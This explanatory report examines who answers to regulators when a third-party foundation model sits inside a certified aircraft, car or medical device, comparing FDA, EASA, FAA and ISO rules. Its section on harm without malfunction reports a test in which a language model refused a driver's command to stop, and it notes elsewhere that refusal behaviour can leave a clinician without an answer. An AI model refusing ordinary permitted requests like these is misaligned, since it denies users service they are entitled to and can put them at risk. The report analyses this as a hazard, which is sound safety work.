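# Who is responsible when a third-party foundation model sits inside a certified product

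## What certification asks of a maker that buys in an AI model

Certification is confirmation by an authority, or a body acting for it, that a product meets the safety rules for its kind before the maker may sell it. Aircraft, cars, medical devices and many industrial machines need some form of it. Makers of these products have begun to build in foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it to others, and the integrator is the company that builds it into a product and answers to the regulator for that product. Certification rules developed around parts whose suppliers could explain how they had made them. The developer of a foundation model often cannot or will not explain this, but the integrator must still get the product certified.

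### Who holds the certificate

Certification procedures differ by sector and country. A carmaker in the European Union needs type-approval, in which a national authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the technical requirements. US carmakers certify their own vehicles. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, does not approve vehicles, but it tests some of them afterwards. An aircraft maker in the United States needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) lists the routes to market: a 510(k) premarket notification where a comparable device is already on sale, a De Novo request where none is, and premarket approval for high-risk devices. In Europe, makers of medical devices and machinery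 put a CE mark on the product after a conformity assessment, which they may carry out themselves for many lower-risk products.

In each of these systems, a single company is responsible for the whole product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the manufacturer is responsible for all aspects of a vehicle's approval, whether or not it took part in every stage of design and construction. US federal rules (GPO, 2014) require an applicant for a type certificate to show compliance with all applicable requirements, tell the FAA how it did so, and certify in a statement that it has complied. Neither provision exempts bought-in parts.

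Approval applies to the finished product because a part's safety depends on what it is used in. A camera good enough for a parking aid may be too slow for emergency braking. According to VDA, the German car industry association, approval of a vehicle type also covers the parts installed in it, but only for that type. Some parts do get their own approval. The FAA can authorise a manufacturer to make an article to a set minimum standard, but its *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* warns that this is not approval to install the article in an aircraft. European component approval exists only where a specific act provides for it, and only for devices intended to be part of a vehicle, which hardly describes a model that its developer trained for any customer and any task.

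The FDA is asking whether developers could submit confidential files about their models to the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorise the model for any device use, and that the device's maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

### Why regulators look at how software came about

A mechanical part can fail because it wears out, and its maker can test samples until they break. Software failures instead come from design mistakes, which are present in every copy and may go unnoticed until a rare combination of inputs exposes them. No test campaign can try every combination, so regulators of critical software want a record of how the team worked as well as test results.

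Aviation has the most developed version of these requirements. Under the rule reprinted by ARSA (2024), a trade body for aircraft repair stations, an applicant for a type certificate submits the type design, test reports and computations. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the type design for software consists of at least the requirements, the design description, the source code, the executable code, an index of the exact configuration and a summary of the work done. The guidelines assume that the applicant follows DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, or its predecessor. An applicant may propose another method but may then need further project-specific guidance from the FAA.

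If an autopilot must disengage when the pilot presses a button, traceability means that a reviewer can follow that requirement to the design, the code that implements it, the test that exercises that code, and the recorded result. Verification means checking each of those steps. Configuration control ties all of it to one identified version, so that the aircraft runs the same software the team tested. FAA reviewers check a sample of this evidence, and may do so at a supplier's premises. Before an official test, inspectors also check that the version number in the equipment matches the approved one. Such evidence is indirect. A careful team can still write a bad program, so the product must also pass its tests.

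How much evidence a maker must produce depends on what a failure could do. In aviation, a safety assessment of the whole system sets the software's level. For medical software, the reference is IEC 62304, an international standard on the software life cycle. MathWorks' *IEC 62304* explains that the standard classifies software by the worst hazardous situation a malfunction could cause, after allowing for protective measures outside the software. The level therefore depends on how the software is used, so the same foundation model could need almost no evidence when it recommends films to passengers and the most demanding evidence when it helps to steer.

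Four schemes recur in this field:

- Aviation has design assurance levels, from E (a failure has no effect on safety) up to A (a failure could be catastrophic).
- Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A up to D, which reflect how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could avert it.
- Industrial equipment has safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 up to 4, each with a stricter limit on how often a safety function may fail.
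- Medical software has software safety classes, from A (no injury, or only acceptable risk) through B (non-serious injury) to C (serious injury or death).

The letter A marks the strictest level in an aircraft but the mildest in a car or a medical device. A proposed second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three medical classes with two levels, but it was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

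Bought-in software without a development record is an old problem, and medical rules call it "software of unknown provenance". IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) bars makers from applying this label to a whole medical device software system, so some part of the product must have a known history.

### What a foundation model is and how it reaches the integrator

Developers train a foundation model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs reproduce patterns in the training data. Nobody writes a requirement for each behaviour or a line of code that implements it. An aviation reviewer therefore cannot trace the model's behaviour from requirement to code to test, even with the developer's full cooperation. The FDA adds that the training datasets are often so large that the model's developers cannot know everything in them.

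The agency also observes that foundation models are typically not made for a single product, and that the companies adapting them usually did not train them. A program that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and one that discusses the pathology report with a patient might both use the same foundation model. In robotics, different machines can likewise use the same vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements.

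Developers supply these models as a hosted service reached over the internet, as weights under a negotiated licence, or as weights that anyone may download. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the leading models of 13 developers as of May 2025. Eight of the 13 were available as a hosted service, and five had openly published weights.

With a hosted service, the product sends each input to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and receives an output. The integrator sees that traffic and the published documentation. It can run as many tests as it is willing to pay for, but each result describes the model that was running that day. It can freeze the model only if the developer offers a fixed version, and only while the developer keeps that version running. It can change the instructions it sends with each request and sometimes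 order fine-tuning (further training on data for a particular task). The developer controls everything else. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusal behaviour, content policies, output formatting and version control among the safety-critical characteristics that a third-party model may influence. For example, a refusal that is harmless in a chat window could leave a clinician without an answer.

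A remotely hosted model can also fall outside rules that cover only the product itself. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI elements within the vehicle and their interactions with elements outside it, but not how those outside elements are developed.

Licensed weights arrive as a file that the integrator runs on its own hardware. The file stays the same unless someone replaces it, so the integrator can keep the product on one identified version of the model, a practice called version pinning. This matters for approval because, as of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device with an "unlocked" model, one that keeps learning in use. The integrator can also run unlimited tests offline, time the model on the product's own processor and, if the file format allows it, examine what happens inside the model. The licence determines whether the integrator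 may fine-tune the model. When negotiating the licence, the integrator can ask for supplier evidence, meaning documents and test results from the supplier that the integrator can use to show the product is safe.

Openly published weights give the integrator the most freedom. Within the terms of the licence, it can inspect, test, freeze and fine-tune its copy without asking anyone, and nobody can switch that copy off remotely. However, it may have no supplier that has agreed to answer its questions or warn it of defects. Open weights also do not guarantee an account of how the model was trained. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies for transparency and found a mean of about 41 points out of 100. Among the five open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

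### What the integrator usually cannot see

Developers tend not to share five kinds of information, each of which would supply part of a normal certification file. The right-hand column gives the public record for the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored.

| Usually hidden | Certification evidence it would have supplied | What the 13 developers made public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Grounds for thinking that the model has met the conditions in which the product will work, and that the test cases are new to it | Eight disclosed none of five basic data properties, such as size and mix of subjects; none adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data |
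| Training process | The development record: plans, methods, tools and configuration | Roughly half described the training stages and their objectives; only IBM released code for training the model |
| Internal tests | Verification results that the integrator could rely on instead of repeating | Twelve published capability results; two gave outsiders enough to reproduce them |
| Known failures | Input to the product's hazard analysis | Four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model; three showed how well their safeguards work |
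| Planned changes | Notice for change control, the procedure that decides which changes need new evidence or new approval | All published a log of changes; six had no published protocol for versions and their retirement |

The gap in the first row is especially harmful. If some test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization, and an integrator who does not know the overlap cannot tell how far to trust the score. The last row has a similar but milder problem, because a change log describes changes that have already happened, and an integrator with an approved product needs to know about them beforehand.

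These figures measure public disclosure. A developer may tell a paying customer more in confidence, so the table overstates how much information a large carmaker with a negotiated contract would lack. It is probably about right for a small firm that signs up on a web page. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores are not fully comparable because the team rewrote many of the questions and added companies in between.

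The spread between companies is more informative than the average. IBM scored 95 and met every criterion on data, computing power and training methods, so a commercial developer can disclose this much, at least for a model like IBM's. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that customers who build on a model take on its risks and so look for assurances. But Amazon, which the study also counts as a business seller, scored only 39, so demand from business customers does not by itself ensure disclosure.

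### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the approval rules for aircraft, vehicles and medical devices, the integrator is responsible to the regulator for the model inside a product. Under the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, for example, a device maker that uses such software "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the safe performance of the device.

The integrator has the records for its own design and tests, while the developer has whatever records exist for the model. The European Union's type-approval regulation addresses a similar split when several manufacturers build a vehicle in stages. Manufacturers at an earlier stage must tell those at the next about any change that may affect an approval. This duty applies between vehicle manufacturers and does not cover the developer of a general-purpose model.

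How an integrator can repair a fault depends on how the model is supplied. An integrator that has the weights can fine-tune the model, add checks around it or go back to an older version. One that rents a hosted service can add checks or switch the function off, but only the developer can change the model itself. Liability law and the contract between the two companies determine who pays for the harm, which may be the integrator, the developer, an insurer or, if a claim fails, the injured person.

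Suppose a warehouse robot relies on a hosted model. The developer updates the model overnight, and the next morning the robot misjudges a shelf and injures a worker. The robot's maker has to explain the accident to the authority, but the developer has the test results that might show what the update changed, and only the developer can correct the model. A court may order the maker to compensate the worker. Whether the maker can recover the money from the developer depends on what they agreed when the maker signed up for the service.

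## How aviation rules treat an off-the-shelf model

Aviation regulators require bought-in software to meet the same objectives as software the aircraft maker writes itself. European guidance now extends this approach to trained models that a company buys or downloads. Meeting the objectives is difficult in both cases because the integrator can submit only evidence that somebody has kept and is willing to share.

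### Bought-in software under DO-178C

DO-178C lists objectives for tracing and testing airborne software, and more of them apply at the stricter levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as a means of showing compliance. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the applicant should satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce all the associated records.

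DO-178C does not exempt commercial off-the-shelf software, so the applicant is expected to fill any gaps in the vendor's records. An engineer who has the source code can often do this by writing down the requirements that the code evidently fulfils and then testing the code against them. This is slow, and hardly possible if the vendor keeps the source code secret.

The standard similarly treats previously developed software, meaning software from an earlier project or product. The applicant can reuse old evidence that still holds, but must redo whatever a new aircraft, a new use or a change to the code has invalidated. According to *DO-248C*, a companion volume that answers common questions about the standard, a customer who has to alter a bought product because the vendor provided no way to select options should treat it as previously developed software, and the objectives stay the same.

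Commercial products also tend to include functions that a particular aircraft does not need. If the customer switches these off, the product contains deactivated code, and the applicant must show that this code will not run by accident and cause harm. This is manageable in conventional software because engineers can usually identify the code behind each function.

### Partial credit for a reusable component

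The FAA has a way for suppliers to avoid repeating all this work for every customer. Under advisory circular AC 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which is still active, a supplier can ask the agency to accept software that forms only part of an airborne system. Previously, integrators had settled such questions project by project with individual FAA offices. A Honeywell certification manager explained in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) that an operating system could not get its own technical standard order because those orders cover avionics functions and their associated hardware.

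The supplier first gets the component approved as part of one project. It can then reuse the component's requirements, source code and other data in later projects if they are unchanged. Aviation Today reported that the next integrator can take credit for the original work without necessarily seeing it.

The credit is partial because the supplier cannot complete every objective in advance. It can show that its code meets the component's own requirements, but it cannot test the component on a computer that another company has not yet chosen, or show that the component's functions suit an aircraft that is still being designed. The integrator has to complete those objectives, so the FAA's circular specifies which data the supplier must hand over.

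Few suppliers used the scheme at first. Jeppesen received an acceptance letter for its electronic-chart software almost five years after the circular appeared. *Jeppesen earns FAA acceptance for electronic charts integration toolkit* (Wood, 2009) describes it as only the second such letter.

A similar scheme could suit a foundation model developer, which could show its files to the regulator without showing them to its customers. But the developer would have to leave the model unchanged, and the scheme would need objectives written for trained models instead of code.

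### EASA's objectives for a reused model

EASA drafted objectives for machine learning in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply its contents to individual certification projects. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which uses evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model's measured performance. EASA applies this to an "AI/ML constituent", roughly the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

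One section of the paper covers models that somebody has already trained, including open-source and commercial ones. Before building one in, the integrator carries out an impact assessment, which is objective RU-01. The integrator has to consider six points:

- whether the model's intended behaviour matches what the product needs;
- whether the model and the product have compatible operational design domains, meaning the stated conditions under which each is meant to work;
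- whether the model performs well enough for the new use;
- whether adequate technical documentation exists for the required level of assurance;
- whether the licence or the law restricts the use;
- how strict a development level the new use demands.

EASA is concerned that a model trained for one task and set of conditions can give inaccurate results when used for a different task or under different conditions. The integrator uses the findings in its certification plans.

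Under objective RU-02, the integrator performs a functional analysis to confirm that a commercial model suits the constituent's requirements and architecture. Under RU-03, the integrator analyses the functions it will not use and prepares to deactivate them. EASA gives the example of a product that needs only a few of a complex model's functions, and expects the integrator to deactivate the rest.

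The remaining objectives depend partly on how the model is supplied. The integrator still has to convert a Category 1 model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. A Category 2 model comes with an inference model already verified on a target platform, for instance as a software library. Its integrator can skip the conversion and several of the tests on the trained model, but still has to verify the finished constituent in its own system. Downloaded weights would normally fall into Category 1. A hosted service fits neither category well, because the model never runs on the aircraft.

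In both categories the integrator must assemble its own test data. Seven further objectives mostly concern how the developer trained the model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe two of these in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*: identifying the training environment, including its hardware and software libraries, and giving quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data. The integrator takes credit for all seven from the model's documentation, but if the documentation is insufficient, the objectives apply to the integrator in full.

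This last rule is little use as a fallback for a foundation model, because the integrator did not run the training and has no training environment to describe. Elsewhere in the section, EASA allows applicants to reconstruct missing records by reverse engineering. That can work for source code, but an integrator cannot tell from a large model's weights which data the developer used or left out. A company could train its own replacement for a small image-recognition network, but few integrators could afford to do the same for a large language model. If the developer will not supply the records, the integrator's realistic options are to choose another model or to persuade EASA to accept different evidence.

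EASA's objectives also change when engineers fine-tune a model, which EASA discusses as transfer learning. In an image network, the early layers detect edges and colours that matter in almost any picture, so engineers usually freeze them and retrain only the last layers on their own images. The table compares the objectives for an unmodified model with those for a fine-tuned one.

| Subject | Commercial model used unchanged | Model the integrator fine-tunes |
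|---|---|---|
| Suitability and unused functions | RU-02 and RU-03 apply | RU-02 and RU-03 apply to the original model |
| Data | Objectives apply to a test set only | Objectives apply to training, validation and test data, with one possible exemption |
| How the model was trained | Credit from the documentation for seven objectives, which apply in full where it falls short | All apply, with no stated credit from the documentation |
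| Tests on the trained model | Apply to Category 1 only | All apply |
| Conversion for the aircraft's computer | Applies to Category 1 only | Applies |
| Methods for explaining the model | Credit from the documentation; other means where it falls short | Credit from the original model, plus an account of the changed one |

An integrator that fine-tunes a model therefore takes on more objectives, although it also produces some of the evidence itself, because it knows its own data and can document its own training run. EASA does not say whether the training objectives then cover only that run or the original training too. If they cover only the integrator's run, a company could fine-tune a poorly documented model for a few hours and submit a complete record of those hours. If they also cover the original training, fine-tuning does not supply the missing evidence about it. The second reading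 fits the purpose of learning assurance better, since most of what a fine-tuned language model can do comes from its original training.

### A worked example: a language model as pilot assistant

EASA's Issue 02 lists an assistant that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot as one possible use. Suppose an integrator wants to use a language model to build such an assistant, and wants it to answer spoken questions about the flight manual too. The integrator downloads openly published weights and runs the model on a computer in the cockpit. The pilot makes every decision, which puts the assistant in EASA's Level 1, assistance to a human. Assume the safety assessment allows assurance level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety.

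The example goes beyond the paper's formal scope. Issue 02 covers machine learning and deep learning, but EASA counted large language models as hybrid AI and left them for later issues. Regulators don't have to accept the result, but the example shows where problems would arise.

**RU-01.** The integrator can carry out the impact assessment, though much of what it finds will be unfavourable. It can read the licence, work out the development level and measure performance on questions with known answers. It is harder to compare the model's intended behaviour with the assistant's, because the developer trained the model to respond to almost any request, while the assistant should answer from one manual and say so when the manual has no answer.

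Comparing operational design domains is harder still, because the developer of a general-purpose model seldom states one that an aviation engineer would recognise. Aviation companies also have little guidance on defining one. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper with contributors from the German Aerospace Center, EASA relies on the concept but gives no further guidance on how to define it. The paper proposes using tables. These suit a runway camera, whose conditions include altitude, approach angle and visibility. For the assistant, the integrator could list languages, flight phases and manual versions, but not every way a tired pilot might phrase a question.

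EASA anticipates that applicants will test a model on every combination of values for each pair of parameters in the domain. With ten parameters of five values each, there are 45 pairs and 25 combinations per pair, which makes 1,125 combinations. A test team can manage that, but the method only works for parameters with a known set of values, which the wording of a question doesn't have.

Documentation is the last weak point in the assessment. If the weights came with little information about the training data, as often happens, the integrator would record a gap under RU-01 and face the same gap under the seven training objectives.

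**RU-02.** The integrator could complete part of the functional analysis by timing the answers, checking that the model fits the computer's memory and counting how often it answers correctly from the manual. But the integrator cannot confirm from the model's design that a requirement will always hold. If the assistant must never suggest a frequency that is missing from the navigation database, inspecting the weights will not show that it meets this requirement. Conventional code could check each suggestion against the database and block any that is not there, so the constituent would meet the requirement even though the model alone does not.

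**RU-03.** The example fails at the analysis of unused functions. The integrator needs a list of what the model can do, but the developer doesn't have one because nobody specified the model's abilities one by one. The model can write poems and translate recipes. More worryingly, it can estimate a landing distance, and a pilot who discovers this may come to rely on its estimates.

Suppose the integrator nonetheless had a complete list. It would still find no separate piece of the model to switch off. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so that a single test case can achieve full structural coverage. The weights that produce a landing distance are largely the ones that produce a sentence about the flight manual. Some functions do sit in separate parts. The integrator could leave out a component that processes images, or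 give the model no means of sending commands to other systems. The rest it can only discourage or block:

- An instruction to refuse other subjects costs almost nothing, but the model may not follow it when somebody words a request unusually.
- Fine-tuning the model to refuse makes this more reliable. The ability may remain, however, and all the objectives for fine-tuned models then apply.
- A filter on questions and answers leaves the model alone and stops whatever it recognises, so its own errors become part of the safety assessment.
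- A fixed menu of outputs is the strongest measure. If the assistant can display only a frequency from the database or the number of a page in the manual, the pilot will never see a landing distance that the model has calculated.

Whether the fixed menu would count as deactivation depends on how EASA reads its own objective. RU-03 refers to the functions of the model, so on a literal reading the integrator fails, because all of those functions remain. EASA might instead accept proof that no unused function can affect the pilot, which is close to what applicants already show for deactivated code. That reading seems more sensible, but an assistant that can only pick from a menu uses little of what makes a language model attractive. The integrator might do better with a small network trained for the task, because it could produce every record for that network itself.

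### European rulemaking since 2024

EASA is now turning the concept papers into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, state that the work will build on Issue 02. The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. In its summary, EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

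The proposal does not yet cover language models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid AI and generative AI. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) said that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, in 2026, would write the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. When EASA (2026) listed its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities that September, it did not mention a second proposal.

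The concept papers are ahead of the rules. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the proposal adds techniques including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. The proposal also extends the guidance to Level 3, advanced automation, where a human may be remote or absent.

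*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an explanatory article on the opening chapters, reports that the proposal cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. This is a change from Issue 02. Neither the announcement nor the article mentions RU-01 to RU-03, so they don't show whether the proposal keeps the duty to deactivate unused functions. An integrator planning a pilot assistant would want to settle that question first.

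EASA is less strict about models that are not used in flight. In the paper for the September conference, it suggests that an AI tool used inside an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer could then use a language model to draft test procedures without any records from the model's developer, as long as a colleague checked each procedure. A cockpit assistant is a harder case because a busy pilot cannot independently check every answer.

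### The unfinished industry standard

For conventional software, the FAA and EASA rely on DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, have been working together since 2019 on a counterpart for machine learning, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to slides on the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn by supervised training and do not change in use, and only systems whose safety assessment calls for no more than level C.

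Language models are hard to fit into that scope. Supervised training uses examples labelled with the correct answer, but developers train language models mainly on unlabelled text and then often refine them with reinforcement learning, which the committee plans to cover in a second issue.

Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026. By late 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, also gave the end of the year.

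Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA worries the standard will come too late for its rulemaking. The FAA, they write, objects that the draft concentrates on how a company develops a model and gives too little weight to evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. An integrator that buys its model has reason to prefer the FAA's view, because it can test a finished model but cannot recover a missing development history.

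### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not issued general rules for machine learning. It works through issue papers, in which the agency and an applicant settle how a novel design can comply with existing regulations. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with less critical functions and with "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, rather than "learning" models, which continue to adapt. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the FAA's principle that accountability must rest with a system's designers and developers. This rules out blaming the AI itself, but it does not settle how an avionics company and an outside model developer would share accountability.

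The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network, and deliberately chose a level D function. It gave the FAA a white paper covering the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders. Being a small part of a larger system did not exempt the network from the usual assurance requirements.

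Collins could describe the training because it had the records. An integrator that licensed a foundation model could describe its own design and tests, but would depend on the developer for the part about training data. Europe's first candidates for certification also aren't much of a precedent for a language model, because each has one defined task. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected them to be systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

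The FAA has told industry which properties of a trained model it will want evidence about. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. An integrator could measure several of these without the developer's help, for example by putting the same question to the pilot assistant in slightly different words and recording how often the answer changes. It would need that help for data completeness, because the applicant must show that the data used to build the model cover the whole range of valid inputs. The integrator can define that range for its own product, but only the foundation model's developer can say whether the training data covered it.

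## How car safety standards divide evidence between supplier and carmaker

Carmakers buy many of a vehicle's parts from other companies, so their main safety standard, ISO 26262, includes rules for sharing the work. It covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A carmaker and its supplier can divide the safety tasks by agreement, the supplier can develop a part in advance for an assumed use, or the carmaker can qualify existing software. Of two newer documents, ISO 21448 deals with systems that cause harm without malfunctioning, and ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI.

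### The development interface agreement

When a supplier develops a safety-related part to order, it signs a development interface agreement with the carmaker. Under Part 8 of the standard (ISO, 2018), they comply jointly with its requirements and agree who is responsible for what, from the first concept until the vehicle is scrapped. The same rules apply between the supplier and its own subcontractors.

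*DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant* (Gerstmayr, 2014), a German slide deck on the standard's first edition, lists what goes into the agreement. Each company names a safety manager. The two companies then write down which tasks each will perform, who will perform them, which documents they will exchange and what safety targets the part must meet. In the standard's example, a supplier is developing a hardware component rated ASIL C, the second-strictest level. It first gives the carmaker evidence of its team's qualifications, its internal rules and its preliminary plans. The carmaker sends a description of the system and its safety concept. During development the supplier reports technical limitations and conflicts in the requirements, and sends updated models of how the component behaves when it fails.

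A foundation model developer that signed such an agreement would have to accept the car's safety targets as requirements on its own work. It would also have to share its training plans, test results and known failures, and report proposed changes. At the two strictest levels, it should also expect the carmaker to assess its work.

Before signing an agreement with a supplier, the carmaker must check that the supplier can develop parts of comparable complexity and ASIL under ISO 26262. The model's developer might not pass this check. A company that trains chatbots has probably never developed anything under the standard and has little reason to start for one customer among thousands, though a company that makes only driving models has a much stronger incentive.

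A carmaker and supplier need no agreement when the supplier takes on no responsibility for safety. They also don't need one for off-the-shelf software that the carmaker has qualified or that the supplier developed as a safety element out of context.

### Parts built on assumed requirements

A safety element out of context is a part that a supplier develops to ISO 26262 before it knows which vehicle will use it. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and builds the part to meet them. Each carmaker then has to confirm that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. Chip makers and operating-system vendors work this way because they sell the same product to many carmakers.

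According to *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a guide from the testing company Intertek, the supplier provides the assumed requirements, its safety analyses, proof that the part meets the requirements, and a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, says the manual covers the constraints on the part's use and the activities needed to integrate it.

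Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions*, show how specific such assumptions can be. They analysed software that plans a car's path and speed, for use in several driving functions and vehicle types. They assumed a German motorway, a speed of at most 130 km/h, no trailer or roof rack, and map data that is always accurate. They also assumed that the planner would receive a complete list of nearby moving objects every 50 milliseconds, with reliable predictions for the next six seconds.

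A carmaker that wanted to allow roof boxes would find a mismatch. Embitel, an engineering company, says a carmaker can accept a mismatch that does not matter for the safety goals, change its own system or safety concept, or have the component changed.

The developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar document. It could list the languages and image types the model handles, the time it needs on a given processor, the uses it does not support and the checks the integrator must add. This would help an integrator even if it met no standard. To call the model a safety element out of context, however, the developer must also have followed ISO 26262 while building it, and a manual written afterwards cannot make up for not having done so. The assumptions would also have to be narrow enough for a carmaker to test, and a claim that the model "understands traffic scenes" is too vague for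 that.

### Qualifying software that already exists

Carmakers can also qualify a finished software component under Clause 12 of Part 8 by specifying what it must do and then verifying that it does. This requires less of the model's developer, which would need to supply a fixed version, a description of the model's intended behaviour and a list of known failures. The carmaker could do much of the testing itself.

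Clause 12 suits fairly simple components. For the rest, ISO has since published *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8926, which covers software not originally developed to ISO 26262. Under a late draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the carmaker classifies the software by how uncertain its development history is and how hard it is to understand and verify. This classification determines whether Clause 12 is enough or the carmaker must do additional work. Either way, the carmaker has to show that unused functions cannot interfere with safety, much as EASA expects for aircraft.

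Under the draft, the carmaker "can" consider the supplier's development rules and processes, but they are not among the prerequisites. A missing development record therefore doesn't automatically block this route, although it adds to the uncertainty the carmaker has to deal with.

A foundation model would do badly on both criteria. The draft suggests measuring complexity by counting lines of code or paths through a program, but these counts capture little of a model's complexity, because a short program can run billions of weights. The draft also lets a company set an upper limit on complexity, above which the draft recommends against using the software. A large language model with its own safety requirements seems likely to exceed that limit.

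| Route | What the developer would sign or supply | Main difficulty with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Development interface agreement | A signed division of tasks, a named safety manager, training and test records, known failures, reports of changes | The developer must work to one carmaker's safety targets |
| Safety element out of context | Assumed requirements, safety analyses, proof of performance, a safety manual | The developer must have followed ISO 26262 from the start |
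| Qualification of existing software | A fixed version, a description of intended behaviour, known failures | The model is too complex and its history too uncertain |

### Harm without a malfunction

Even a complete set of ISO 26262 evidence would leave out much of the risk, because that standard does not cover hazards that come from how a system performs when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, first published as a full standard in 2022, covers these hazards under the term "safety of the intended functionality".

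The standard deals with weaknesses in a system and the conditions in the world that expose them. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of a model that fails to detect an animal, or mistakes it for something else, because of a gap in its specification. The weakness does no harm until an animal is on the road. No component has broken, and every copy of the model would make the same mistake.

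For a foundation model, this is the more important kind of failure. Without a specification for each behaviour, it is often unclear whether a bad output counts as a malfunction. For example, a model that refuses to answer may be doing what its developer trained it to do.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports such a refusal. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech, passes the text to a language model and runs the command the model selects. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models on a laptop. When told "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request.

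In another case, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. With Claude Opus 4.5, the speech recogniser returned an empty text, but the model still selected a lane change to the left. Responsibility for that error is hard to assign because the recogniser failed to transcribe the request, the language model chose an action without it, and whoever assembled the system let the command through.

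Delay was also a problem. GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds to go from speech to command, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 86 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which generates intermediate reasoning before answering, once took 105 seconds.

Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can occur, and make no estimate of how often they do. Thirty commands are too few to estimate a rate, and newer models have since replaced all four. The refusal is still a useful example because the developer and the carmaker could each have considered their own part correct. Caution about unusual requests is reasonable in a chatbot, and relaying every command to the model is a reasonable way to build a demonstration. The hazard came from combining them, so the integrator has to analyse the whole system even when it has good evidence for the model.

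### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to adapt both standards to AI. ISO can issue a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard. Conventional software around the model stays under ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a non-AI component that prepares the model's inputs.

The specification is deliberately general because, according to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. The specification focuses on helping each project build its own safety argument. Four of its topics matter most for a third-party model.

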